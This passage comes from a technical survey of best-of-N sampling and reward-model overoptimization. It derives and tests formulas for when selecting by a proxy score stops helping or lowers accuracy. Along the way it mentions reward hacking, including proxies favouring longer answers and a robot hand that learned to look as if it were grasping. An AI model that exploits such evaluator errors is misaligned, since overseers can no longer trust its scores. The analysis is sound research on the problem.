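Subtracting 1 from z² makes the average over all answers equal to μ. Let E(N) be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws and E₂(N) the expected square of that maximum. The expected quality of the chosen answer is exactly

V_N = μ + aE(N) − b(E₂(N) − 1)

For large N, E(N) is close to √(2 ln N), E₂(N) is close to 2 ln N, and d² is close to ln N. To leading order, therefore,

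V_N − μ ≈ √2·a·d − 2b·d²

This is Gao and colleagues' formula with α = √2·a and β = 2b. The linear term is the Gaussian prediction, in which b is zero and a is the correlation ρ times the standard deviation of quality. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where the chosen answer's normal score is typically about √2·d = a/(2b). The quadratic calibration curve peaks at the same score, so best-of-N does best when the chosen answer is typically at the top of that curve.

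Leading-order approximations for the normal maximum are usually poor, but this one works better because E(N) happens to be almost proportional to d. Their ratio only increases from 1.28 at N = 2 to 1.35 at N = 60,000. The quadratic term converges more slowly, but fitting α and β to data corrects most of the difference. The table shows this for a = 0.5 and b = 0.08, with α and β fitted only to the exact values at N = 10 and N = 1,000.

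| N | d | Exact quality gain | Fitted d(α − βd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.816 | 0.814 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.750 | 0.764 |

Under this assumption, a parabola fitted up to N = 1,000 predicts quality at N = 60,000 to within 0.014, as in the original experiment. V_N is linear in a and b, so the curve averaged over prompts has the average coefficients, and the result still holds.

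The derivation also shows why a good fit is weak evidence about the cause of the decline. Between N = 1 and N = 60,000, the typical winner's normal score moves from 0 to about 4.3, and many smooth curves with one gentle bend look like a parabola over that range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar humps in models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. A parabola in d fitted the models' win rates about as well as d(α − β ln d), the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

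The parabola can't hold indefinitely either, since it implies that quality eventually falls without limit.

### Other possible shapes

An imperfect proxy does not always produce a hump. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy is wrong by the same constant for every answer, so it still ranks answers perfectly and more samples never hurt.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which they call "reward grokking"), or fall throughout. The parabola can take all four, depending on the signs of α and β.

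They also present a theorem that quality under best-of-N always has one of these shapes, for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality. Stated this generally, it is false. Suppose that an answer at quantile u is correct with probability

1/3 + 2u/3 − u^10 + u^1000

Accuracy is then 0.58 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 2, 0.18 at N = 100 and 0.91 at N = 10,000, so the curve has a peak and a trough. The theorem also requires that the calibration curve change direction at most once. The shape theorem of Gui and colleagues then gives the same conclusion.

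### The proxy's own curve

Predicting the proxy reward requires no assumption about errors, so it might be easier than predicting quality. If scores are Gaussian for every prompt, the average proxy reward of the chosen answer should be almost linear in d, curving very slightly upward.

Gao and colleagues could not fit this curve well. The measured scores bent slightly downward, and a straight line through the origin fitted poorly. The fitted parabola's forecasts were consistently too low at large N, where the scores seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d.

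A possible explanation is that the scores have a Gaussian upper tail that is narrower than the rest of the distribution. Li and colleagues' method for forecasting the best score allows for this by fitting only the top scores. The predicted curve bends early, where the winners move from the body of the distribution into the tail, and at large N it becomes a line in d that doesn't pass through the origin. Gao and colleagues tried only a line through the origin, and one with a free intercept might have fit better at large N.

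Mroueh shows that the tail also limits how much any method can gain at a given KL divergence. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√2·d. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the best possible policy under a KL penalty reaches this limit exactly, but notes that rewards in practice are not usually Gaussian. With Gaussian rewards, best-of-N achieves 91% to 96% of the limit for N from 2 to 60,000.

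### Heavy tails or answer-dependent errors

Independent Gaussian errors can't make quality fall, so something else must have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The main candidates are independent errors with heavy tails and errors that depend on the kind of answer.

The proxy's curve is evidence against heavy-tailed errors. If the errors are independent, a heavy tail in them must also appear in the scores. For example, with a Pareto tail of index 5, the best score would grow by a factor of about 2.3 between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000. A score proportional to d grows by a factor of 1.3, and the measured curves were close to that. This doesn't rule out all independent errors, because a light-tailed error can also produce a decline if its density isn't log-concave.

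Independent errors never make best-of-N worse on average than a single random answer, so a sharper test is whether any proxy's gold score clearly falls below its starting value. If it does, that proxy's errors are not independent of quality. The parabola returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance to its peak, so a proxy whose gold score peaks around N = 32 should be back at the level of a random answer by N = 60,000, and one that peaks earlier should be below that level by then.

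Gao and colleagues favour answer-dependent errors. They suggest that the linear term reflects ordinary noise and that the β term comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

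Human comparisons show such an error directly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the improved version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. When an edit made the summary longer, both rates were 89%. Best-of-N selects for this kind of bias. In AlpacaFarm, single answers averaged 278 characters and best-of-16 answers averaged 570. But crowdworkers there also preferred longer answers, so not all of the extra length was an error by their standard.

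When Yu and colleagues added a penalty for unusual answers, quality kept rising with N instead of peaking and falling. We would not expect the penalty to help if errors were unrelated to the kind of answer. Together with the light-tailed scores, this result makes answer-dependent errors the more likely explanation, although the experiments used different models and tasks.

### How much more preference data helps

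Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of training data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposes one. Its theory treats possible answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of them are relevant to each prompt.

A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers. It contains no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The most that any method can do is pick the best relevant answer among those it has seen, of which there are at most about 2pM. A limit K on the KL divergence restricts the gain separately. Combining the two gives

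gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Up to constants, this is √(min(K, ln M)). The bound can't be improved by much. Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers takes about M comparisons and ranks the set completely. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large M and K, choosing the best relevant answer from this set comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so the bound rises until N reaches roughly 5pM and is flat after that. The useful number of samples would then grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The flat bound is consistent with quality falling at larger N, but doesn't imply that it will.

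The theory leaves out the main reason for training a reward model, which is to score answers that nobody has compared. Taken literally, it predicts no gain on new prompts with new answers, which are what the experiment used. The experiment therefore tests the shape of the formula but not the mechanism behind it.

The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and made 300 comparisons for each. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so a larger M also meant more varied training data. They then tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded its highest average gold score across all values of N. A user could reach that score only by knowing the best N.

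For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in √(ln M) fitted peak quality only slightly better than one in ln M. Both fitted far better than a line in √M, which explained 80% of the variance, or a line in M, which explained 57%. With noisy labels, ln M did slightly better than √(ln M), explaining 95.4% of the variance against 95.1%. Significance tests could not separate the two formulas in any of the four settings with the smallest proxy, but they favoured √(ln M) for both larger proxies when the labels were exact.

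Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, a straight line in ln M explains about 99.8% of the variation in √(ln M), so even slight noise hides the difference between the two curves. The fits also include a free intercept, which the bound doesn't have.

In practice, the choice between the √(ln M) and ln M formulas hardly matters. If both agree at M = 600 and M = 300,000, their predictions for the improvement over M = 600 differ by only 10% at 30 million comparisons. Both also imply strongly diminishing returns, since doubling M from 150,000 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by 3% and ln M by 6%.

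The results held when label noise reversed about a third of the labels. They also held when soft selection replaced best-of-N. The Gaussian assumption was less accurate. On four prompts examined in detail, the gold scores departed from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails, and all four distributions were skewed towards low scores. The formula may therefore hold more generally than its derivation implies, or the data may be too coarse to show where it fails.

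### Curves with human judges

Few experiments have used people to judge best-of-N at several values of N. In *WebGPT*, people preferred the answer a reward model ranked highest out of 64 to a single answer 68% of the time. *WebGPT* also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the answers chosen by the first. Its scores predicted human preference well for N up to 64. *WebGPT* warns that such predictions will be too high at large enough N, because selection eventually finds answers that the second model overrates too.

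Stiennon and colleagues went further, up to N = 2,048, using human judgments of Reddit summaries. They compared selection by three learned reward models with selection by ROUGE, an older score that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports that human preference clearly rose and then fell as reinforcement learning optimized against an earlier reward model. With the strongest optimization, higher reward went with lower human preference. But the paper includes samples from a model as far as 250 nats from the original, and best-of-N would need around 10^109 answers to get that far. At N = 2,048, it is only 6.6 nats away.

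AlpacaFarm allows a rough test of the Gaussian prediction with human judges. Crowdworkers compared each method's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The original model won 44.3% of the time, best-of-16 won 51%, and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%. The expected maximum of 1,024 normal draws is 1.84 times that of 16. If the gain in Bradley–Terry score had grown by the same factor, best-of-1,024 would have won about 57% of the time.

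The six-point shortfall is consistent with a calibration curve that bends downward, but it is only about one and a half standard errors. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points, and the prediction also carries the errors of the two rates used to compute it. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the original model sampled its single answers at a lower temperature than the one used for best-of-N.

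### What a gold model cannot show

Gao and colleagues give an example that shows the main weakness of their method. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
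| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selects the correct answer, a sponge, but best-of-30 selects a wrong one. That wrong answer has a lower gold score than the sponge, but the pothole, selected at N = 30,000, has a higher one and is the best answer of all by gold score.

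A gold model can reveal only the proxy errors that it does not share. In this experiment, the proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels. If both overrate confident nonsense, selecting for it raises the gold score, and the measured curve will look better than a curve based on human judgments. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

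Human verdicts have a similar problem, because people may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. OpenAI also cautions that human preferences can fail to measure what really matters. An experiment with a gold model treats the model's scores as the truth, so it can't measure the gap between human verdicts and what people actually want.

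A substitute judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it will produce the right curve. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. When Dubois and colleagues used this judge for both training and evaluation, they found no decline in quality, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels and human judges, quality did decline, and reinforcement learning performed better.

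AlpacaFarm suggests that win rates eventually declined with human labels but not with GPT-4's because GPT-4's verdicts vary much less than people's, whose disagreements may make the reward model worse. The decline reappeared when the labels came from 13 simulated annotators and a quarter of them were reversed at random. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found a decline with perfectly consistent labels.

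## Right or wrong answers: two tails compete

A mathematics problem with a known solution needs no gold model, because every answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-N then succeeds exactly when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. Yano and colleagues base their theory on comparing these two maxima.

### Splitting the draws

If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, N attempts contain about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Yano and colleagues treat these as two samples with separate score distributions, and apply the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem to the maximum of each. The number of correct answers varies from run to run, but they show that this hardly matters for large N, provided that the chance of success doesn't change abruptly with that number. The split works poorly when Np is small,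 because many runs then contain no correct answer.

Let b_c and b_w be the typical highest scores of the correct and incorrect groups, and let s_c and s_w be the scales of their random scatter. The outcome for large N depends on the lead of the correct group, measured in units of scatter:

D = (b_c − b_w) / s_w

If s_c/s_w approaches a positive constant, accuracy tends to one when D goes to infinity, to zero when D goes to minus infinity, and to a value in between when D converges to a finite limit. If one scatter becomes negligible relative to the other, the same rule holds with the lead measured in units of the larger scatter.

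The last case occurs, for example, when a scorer gives correct and incorrect answers the same distribution of scores. D then tends to ln(p/(1 − p)), and accuracy stays at p. Yano and colleagues expect such limits to be very rare in practice, because two Gaussian score distributions produce one only if they are identical. But exponential tails produce them easily, as the earlier 64% plateau for Laplace errors shows.

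### Four curves from Gaussian scores

Suppose that scores are Gaussian, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers and μ_w and σ_w for incorrect ones. The highest correct score is then near μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln N), and the highest incorrect score is near μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln N). The gap between the means stays fixed while √(2 ln N) grows, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually supplies the highest score, however low its mean. The means determine the limit only if the standard deviations are equal.

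At small N, the means matter more. With two answers, the scorer affects the outcome only if exactly one of them is correct, so accuracy is

V_2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

where A is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. The second answer helps if A is above 1/2. For Gaussian scores, A = Φ((μ_c − μ_w)/√(σ_c² + σ_w²)), which is above 1/2 exactly when μ_c is larger than μ_w.

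The two conditions together give four shapes. In the table, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4. The single-try success rate is 0.3 in the rows where correct answers have the higher mean and 0.7 in the others.

| Scores of correct answers | N = 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1 |
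| Higher mean, narrower spread | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Lower mean, wider spread | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |

Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" changes every accuracy V into 1 − V, so the lower half of the table follows from the upper half. When correct answers have a higher mean but a narrower spread, accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. This is overoptimization, and here it occurs without any heavy tails.

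Yano and colleagues describe these shapes as typical, and their simulations with Gaussian scores reproduced all four. The shape theorem of Gui and colleagues shows that the shapes are exact for Gaussian scores. The logarithm of the ratio between the two score densities is then quadratic in the score, so the calibration curve turns at most once, and so does the curve of accuracy against N. With other distributions, the accuracy curve's start and limit don't determine its shape in between.

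### Estimating the turning point

For the rise-and-fall case, Yano and colleagues estimate where the incorrect answers catch up by setting the two approximate maxima equal. This happens when √(2 ln N) equals the gap in means divided by the gap in standard deviations, so

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, the ratio is 2.5 and N* is e^3.125, or about 23.

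In the table's example, accuracy peaks at N = 8 or 9. The formula overstates both maxima because it relies on √(2 ln N). At N = 23, it puts both at 3.5, on a scale where incorrect scores average zero. With about 7 correct and 16 incorrect answers, the true average maxima are 2.35 for the correct answers and 2.47 for the incorrect ones. The formula also assumes N draws for each group, so its prediction doesn't depend on p, but the best N falls from about 10 at p = 0.1 to about 7 at p = 0.5. Yano and colleagues mention a refinement that uses Np and N(1 − p) instead, but for p = 0.3 the resulting equation has no solution in this example.

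Accuracy peaks at the N where one more draw stops helping, and even an exact crossover would not give that N. When the two maxima are level, right and wrong answers are about equally likely to win. If accuracy climbs well above 50%, it must therefore peak before it falls back to that level. With p = 0.5, accuracy peaks at N ≈ 7, but the average maxima don't become equal until N ≈ 200. Yano and colleagues describe N* as a rough scale, not the exact optimum.

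The calibration curve gives a better estimate of where accuracy peaks. In the example, the ratio of the density of correct scores to that of incorrect scores is highest at 2.04, and with p = 0.3, 90.5% of answers score lower than that. An additional draw matters most near quantile N/(N+1), so Gui and colleagues' rule of thumb puts the peak near N = 0.905/0.095 ≈ 9.5. The crossover estimate, N = 23, is much further off, but using it lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points here because accuracy changes little near its peak.

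### How fast accuracy approaches one

A perfect checker fails only when no answer is correct, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. An imperfect scorer can also fail by ranking an incorrect answer above the best correct one, and more draws bring more incorrect answers that might outscore it. In the table's example where correct answers have the higher mean and the wider spread, about 0.15% of runs fail at N = 1,000, even though the chance that no answer is correct is only about 10^−155.

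The Gaussian tail gives the rate directly. Suppose first that the means are equal and measure scores from there. The best correct score is near σ_c√(2 ln N), and the chance that a given incorrect answer exceeds it is roughly

exp(−σ_c² · 2 ln N / (2σ_w²)) = N^(−(σ_c/σ_w)²)

There are about N incorrect answers, up to a constant factor, so the expected number above the best correct one is about N^(1 − (σ_c/σ_w)²). If σ_c is larger than σ_w, the failure rate therefore falls as a power of N with exponent

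(σ_c/σ_w)² − 1

apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of N. An appendix to the paper by Yano and colleagues derives the same exponent and supplies these factors.

The slow factors can matter in practice. If the means differ, one such factor is roughly exp(−σ_c(μ_c − μ_w)√(2 ln N)/σ_w²). In the example, the exponent is 1.4² − 1 = 0.96, but between N = 128 and N = 1,000 failure falls as if the exponent were 1.3. Extrapolating to very large N with an exponent fitted over this range would be too optimistic.

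When the standard deviations are equal, the exponent is zero and only the slow factors remain. Gui and colleagues prove that the failure rate then falls more slowly than any power of N. If the means are 1 apart, both standard deviations are 1 and p = 0.3, the failure rate is about 8% at N = 1,000 and 1.4% at N = 1,000,000.

The calculation generalizes to other tails. Suppose that near the top of the score range

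P(incorrect answer scores above s) ≈ P(correct answer scores above s)^θ

with θ above 1. The best correct answer lies where the probability on the right, before raising it to the power θ, is about 1/N, so failure falls as N^(−(θ − 1)). For Gaussian scores with equal means, θ is (σ_c/σ_w)², apart from logarithmic factors. For Pareto tails it is the index of the incorrect scores divided by that of the correct ones. If the indices are 4 and 2, the failure rate falls as 1/N. Scores that share a ceiling follow the same rule, with the Weibull exponents in place of the Pareto indices.

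### Why the limit law misses rare failures

The main text of the paper by Yano and colleagues uses the Gumbel law to derive a Gaussian exponent of 2(σ_c/σ_w − 1), which is smaller than the direct result by (σ_c/σ_w − 1)². The difference is small if the spreads are similar, but for σ_c/σ_w = 2 the exponents are 2 and 3. Ten times as many samples would then cut failures by a factor of 100 according to the Gumbel formula and 1,000 according to the direct one.

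The Gumbel law treats the Gaussian tail as exponential, with the slope the tail has near the best incorrect score. This is accurate close to that score, but the best correct score is 2(σ_c/σ_w − 1) ln N scatter units higher, a distance that grows with N. The Gaussian tail gets steeper over that distance, so incorrect answers reach the best correct score less often than the Gumbel law predicts. On a logarithmic scale, the Gaussian tail is a parabola and the Gumbel law replaces it with a tangent line. The missing (σ_c/σ_w − 1)² comes from the gap between the two.

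Convergence to the Gumbel law doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the absolute error of a probability. Yano and colleagues prove that the error in accuracy is at most the sum of the errors for the two maxima. Lei and colleagues recount Hall's result that, for Gaussian scores, those errors shrink no faster than 1/ln N. Since 1/ln N is 0.14 at N = 1,000, such a bound is almost useless for estimating a failure rate of 0.15%. In the example, the limit law gives a failure rate of about 0.5%, more than three times the actual rate.

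*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives the error from each step of the approximation. Treating the number of scores above a high threshold as a Poisson variable adds an error of order only (ln N)/N. Converting the Gaussian tail into the Gumbel form then adds errors of up to order (ln ln N)²/ln N. For rare failures, the exact Gaussian tail is therefore a better way to estimate how many incorrect answers score above the best correct one.

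Yano and colleagues note that the exponent changes once they account for this error, but they also found that the Gumbel-based formula matched accuracy well in simulations. These findings are compatible because a threefold error in a failure rate of 0.15% changes accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

### The ROC curve

Unlike means, spreads and tails, the ROC curve doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. For each score threshold, let T be the share of correct answers scoring at or above it (the true positive rate) and F the share of incorrect answers scoring at or above it (the false positive rate). The curve plots T against F as the threshold falls from the top of the range, ending at (1, 1). Its slope at each threshold is the density of correct answers' scores there divided by the density of incorrect answers' scores.

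Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this curve and p together determine the accuracy of best-of-N on a problem:

V_N = 1 − (1 − p) N ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

Here ψ(F) is the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold with false positive rate F. Each of the N answers is incorrect with probability 1 − p. If the threshold is set at an incorrect answer's score, F is uniform between 0 and 1. That answer is selected if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). For a perfect checker, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

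The gain from the second answer depends on the area under the whole curve, which equals A. As N grows, only the strictest thresholds matter. If the curve starts at the origin with slope g, accuracy tends to

pg / (pg + 1 − p)

With p = 0.3, accuracy approaches 63% if the slope is 4, 30% if it is 1, and 0% if it is 0. In the Gaussian case with σ_c above σ_w, the slope at the origin is infinite, so accuracy approaches 100%. Gui and colleagues derive the same limits from the density ratio. They add that the distribution with the heavier tail wins. If the tails are equally heavy, the one with the larger spread wins, and the means matter only if the spreads are also equal.

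If the curve starts above the origin, a fraction T(0) of correct answers score higher than every incorrect answer. Best-of-N picks a correct answer whenever the sample includes one of these, so the probability of failure is at most (1 − pT(0))^N, which falls exponentially with N.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls with N if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The calibration curve then never falls either, so this result agrees with the shape theorem. If correct and incorrect answers have Gaussian scores with unequal spreads, the ROC curve always fails to be concave at one end. When the incorrect scores have the wider spread, that end is the origin, and best-of-N eventually fails as N grows.

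### Two scorers that look alike at small N

Dorner and colleagues show that, for concave ROC curves made of straight segments, the failure rate is 1 − p times a weighted average of terms x^(N−1), where each x is at most 1. This is similar to the average of exponentials that gave the power law for coverage, except that the earlier average was over different problems and this one is within a single problem. A term with x = 1 never shrinks as N grows, but it is hard to notice at small N.

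For example, with p = 0.3, one scorer might place two-thirds of the correct answers above every incorrect one and rank all the other answers at random. Another might have a top group that contains 69% of the correct answers and 2.2% of the incorrect ones, with answers ranked at random within the group and below it.

| N | No incorrect answers at the top | 2.2% of incorrect answers at the top |
|---|---|---|
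| 2 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 4 | 0.642 | 0.634 |
| 8 | 0.853 | 0.822 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.930 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.93 |

Measuring accuracy up to N = 4 would hardly distinguish them. Dorner and colleagues prove a stronger result for scorers whose accuracy tends to a limit below one as N grows. For any such scorer and any finite range of N, there are two other scorers with almost the same accuracy throughout that range, one whose accuracy tends to zero and one whose accuracy tends to one. Even if accuracy must be a concave function of N, a limit of one is still possible.

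Pass/fail verifiers have the same two phases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies choosing at random among the answers a verifier accepts. The success rate differs from that of a verifier that never accepts an incorrect answer by at most N times the false positive rate. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p = 0.1, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones. At N = 10, the success rate is 59%, compared with 61% if the verifier accepted no incorrect answers. At N = 100, the figures are 91% and almost 100%, and further samples hardly help.

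To test their formulas, Dorner and colleagues had language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families answer a few questions from GSM8K 1,000 times each. Other models from these families graded the answers from 0 to 10. The predicted accuracies closely matched the simulated ones, but this match mainly checks the algebra, because the ROC curves and the simulations came from the same answers. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for different verifiers up to N = 3 and then diverged, much as in the table.

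### Rejection sampling on the same curve

Rejection sampling draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Its accuracy is the share of correct answers among those above the threshold:

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The average number of draws is 1/(pT + (1 − p)F), so a stricter threshold requires more draws. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches the same limit as for best-of-N, because the slope of the ROC curve at the origin determines both limits.

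At a limited budget, Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling with an average of N draws is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave. A short proof uses quantiles. The accepted answer's quantile is uniform between 1 − 1/N and 1, as in the earlier comparison with one-at-a-time drawing, so the chance that it is at most u is 1 − N(1 − u), or zero if that is negative. For best-of-N the chance is u^N, which is at least as large by Bernoulli's inequality. Rejection sampling therefore tends to return higher-ranked answers, which are at least as likely to be correct as lower-ranked ones when the ROC curve is concave.

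Rejection sampling can have a large advantage over best-of-N. With a perfect checker and a probability p = 0.3 that each draw is correct, it always returns a correct answer and needs 3.3 draws on average, while best-of-4 succeeds 76% of the time. Best-of-N keeps drawing even after it has found a correct answer.

Without concavity, returning higher-ranked answers can lower accuracy. In the rise-and-fall example, rejection sampling with an average of 128 draws is right 32% of the time, compared with 35% for best-of-128.

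Dorner and colleagues also compared the methods on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH500, with Qwen3-1.7B generating the answers. They capped rejection sampling at 25 draws per question and counted a question as failed if no answer reached the threshold. Rejection sampling did better at small budgets, but the gap disappeared at larger ones. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at small budgets but clearly differed at larger ones.

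Best-of-N still has advantages: it draws a fixed number of samples, can draw them in parallel, and needs no threshold, which might have to differ from prompt to prompt.

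## Reasoning and coding tasks: observed curves and stopping rules

When the scorer is imperfect, drawing more samples can stop helping or even reduce accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues found evidence of this in 2021 in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced the GSM8K word problems. They trained a verifier to judge solutions and had it choose from increasingly large samples. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suspected that sampling more solutions eventually produces wrong ones that fool the verifier.

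Brown and colleagues found a plateau instead when they selected answers by majority vote or with a reward model. On the MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between N = 100 and N = 10,000, but the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. At N = 10,000, nearly every problem had a correct answer among its samples, but this method still chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems.

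A flat average can hide problems that move in opposite directions. To find out whether it does, we need curves for individual problems.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues scored Brown and colleagues' stored answers with six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark. Four are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is RAMO. The data cover 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers each, from GSM8K, MATH, the Lean proofs and CodeContests. For each N, Yano and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each pair's answers and averaged the results.

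The table gives accuracy over all problems and over the group in which Yano and colleagues saw overoptimization.

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Declining group, N = 32 | Declining group, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
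| Allen Institute 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

With all four reward models, overall accuracy rose 3 to 6 points between N = 32 and N = 8,192, and was still rising at that point. In the declining group, accuracy collapsed with three of the four models.

Part of that collapse may be due to chance. A sample of 8,192 drawn without replacement from a pool of 10,000 contains the pool's highest-scoring answer 82% of the time, so accuracy on a problem at that N depends mostly on whether that answer is correct. Suppose a reward model's top choice is right 64% of the time on every problem, up from 30% for a single answer. On about a third of the problems, the top answer in the pool will be wrong and the measured curve will fall towards zero, although none of the curves would fall if they were averaged over many fresh pools. If problems were placed in the declining group because their measured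 curves fell, the group includes such cases.

### What the score distributions predict

Yano and colleagues also compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers. They report averages for 18 combinations of three answer sets and six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Under the Gaussian theory, a higher mean and smaller variance for correct answers make accuracy rise at first and later fall to zero as N grows.

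Of the individual problems, 71% met both conditions. In another 10%, incorrect answers had the higher mean and the wider spread, so accuracy should fall from the start. If the Gaussian theory held for arbitrarily large N, best-of-N would eventually fail on about four problems in five. The measured averages show no sign of this up to N = 8,192.

One reason is that the 71% includes problems with only a tiny difference in spread. With the Skywork Qwen3-8B scorer on MATH answers from Pythia-12B, the average variances are 19 for correct answers and 20 for incorrect ones, and the means are 4.4 apart. For a problem with these values, the crossover formula puts the start of the predicted decline beyond N = 10^80, even allowing for rounding, so nobody could observe it.

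A second reason is that variance also reflects unusually low scores, which best-of-N never selects. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers have a longer tail on the low side than on the high side with all six reward models. The scores of correct answers are skewed the same way with five of the six. Variance is therefore a poor guide to the upper tail of either group.

Yano and colleagues fitted nine families of distributions to the reward scores of Pythia-12B's MATH answers and applied the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. With RAMO, a normal distribution passed for 47% of the sets of correct answers but only 5% of the sets of incorrect ones. With Skywork Qwen3-8B, it passed for 9% of the incorrect sets, and a skewed normal for 41%. They conclude that families covered by extreme value theory describe the scores reasonably well. However,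 the formulas for the turning point assume normal scores, and for several reward models the normal distribution fits worst for incorrect answers, whose upper tail causes the decline.

Even a pass is weak evidence about large N, because the reported likelihoods imply that each fit to incorrect answers used only about 300 scores. A sample that small can't show much about scores that only one answer in 8,000 reaches.

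### Thirty-two answers per prompt

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in task averages. They used a public collection with about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: MATH, GPQA (science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MBPP+ (Python problems), and IFEval (instruction following). Each prompt has 32 answers from one of four 2024 chat models. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

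The tail excess for each combination is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all 32. It was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+. Accuracy figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Correct answer outscores incorrect one | Tail excess | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
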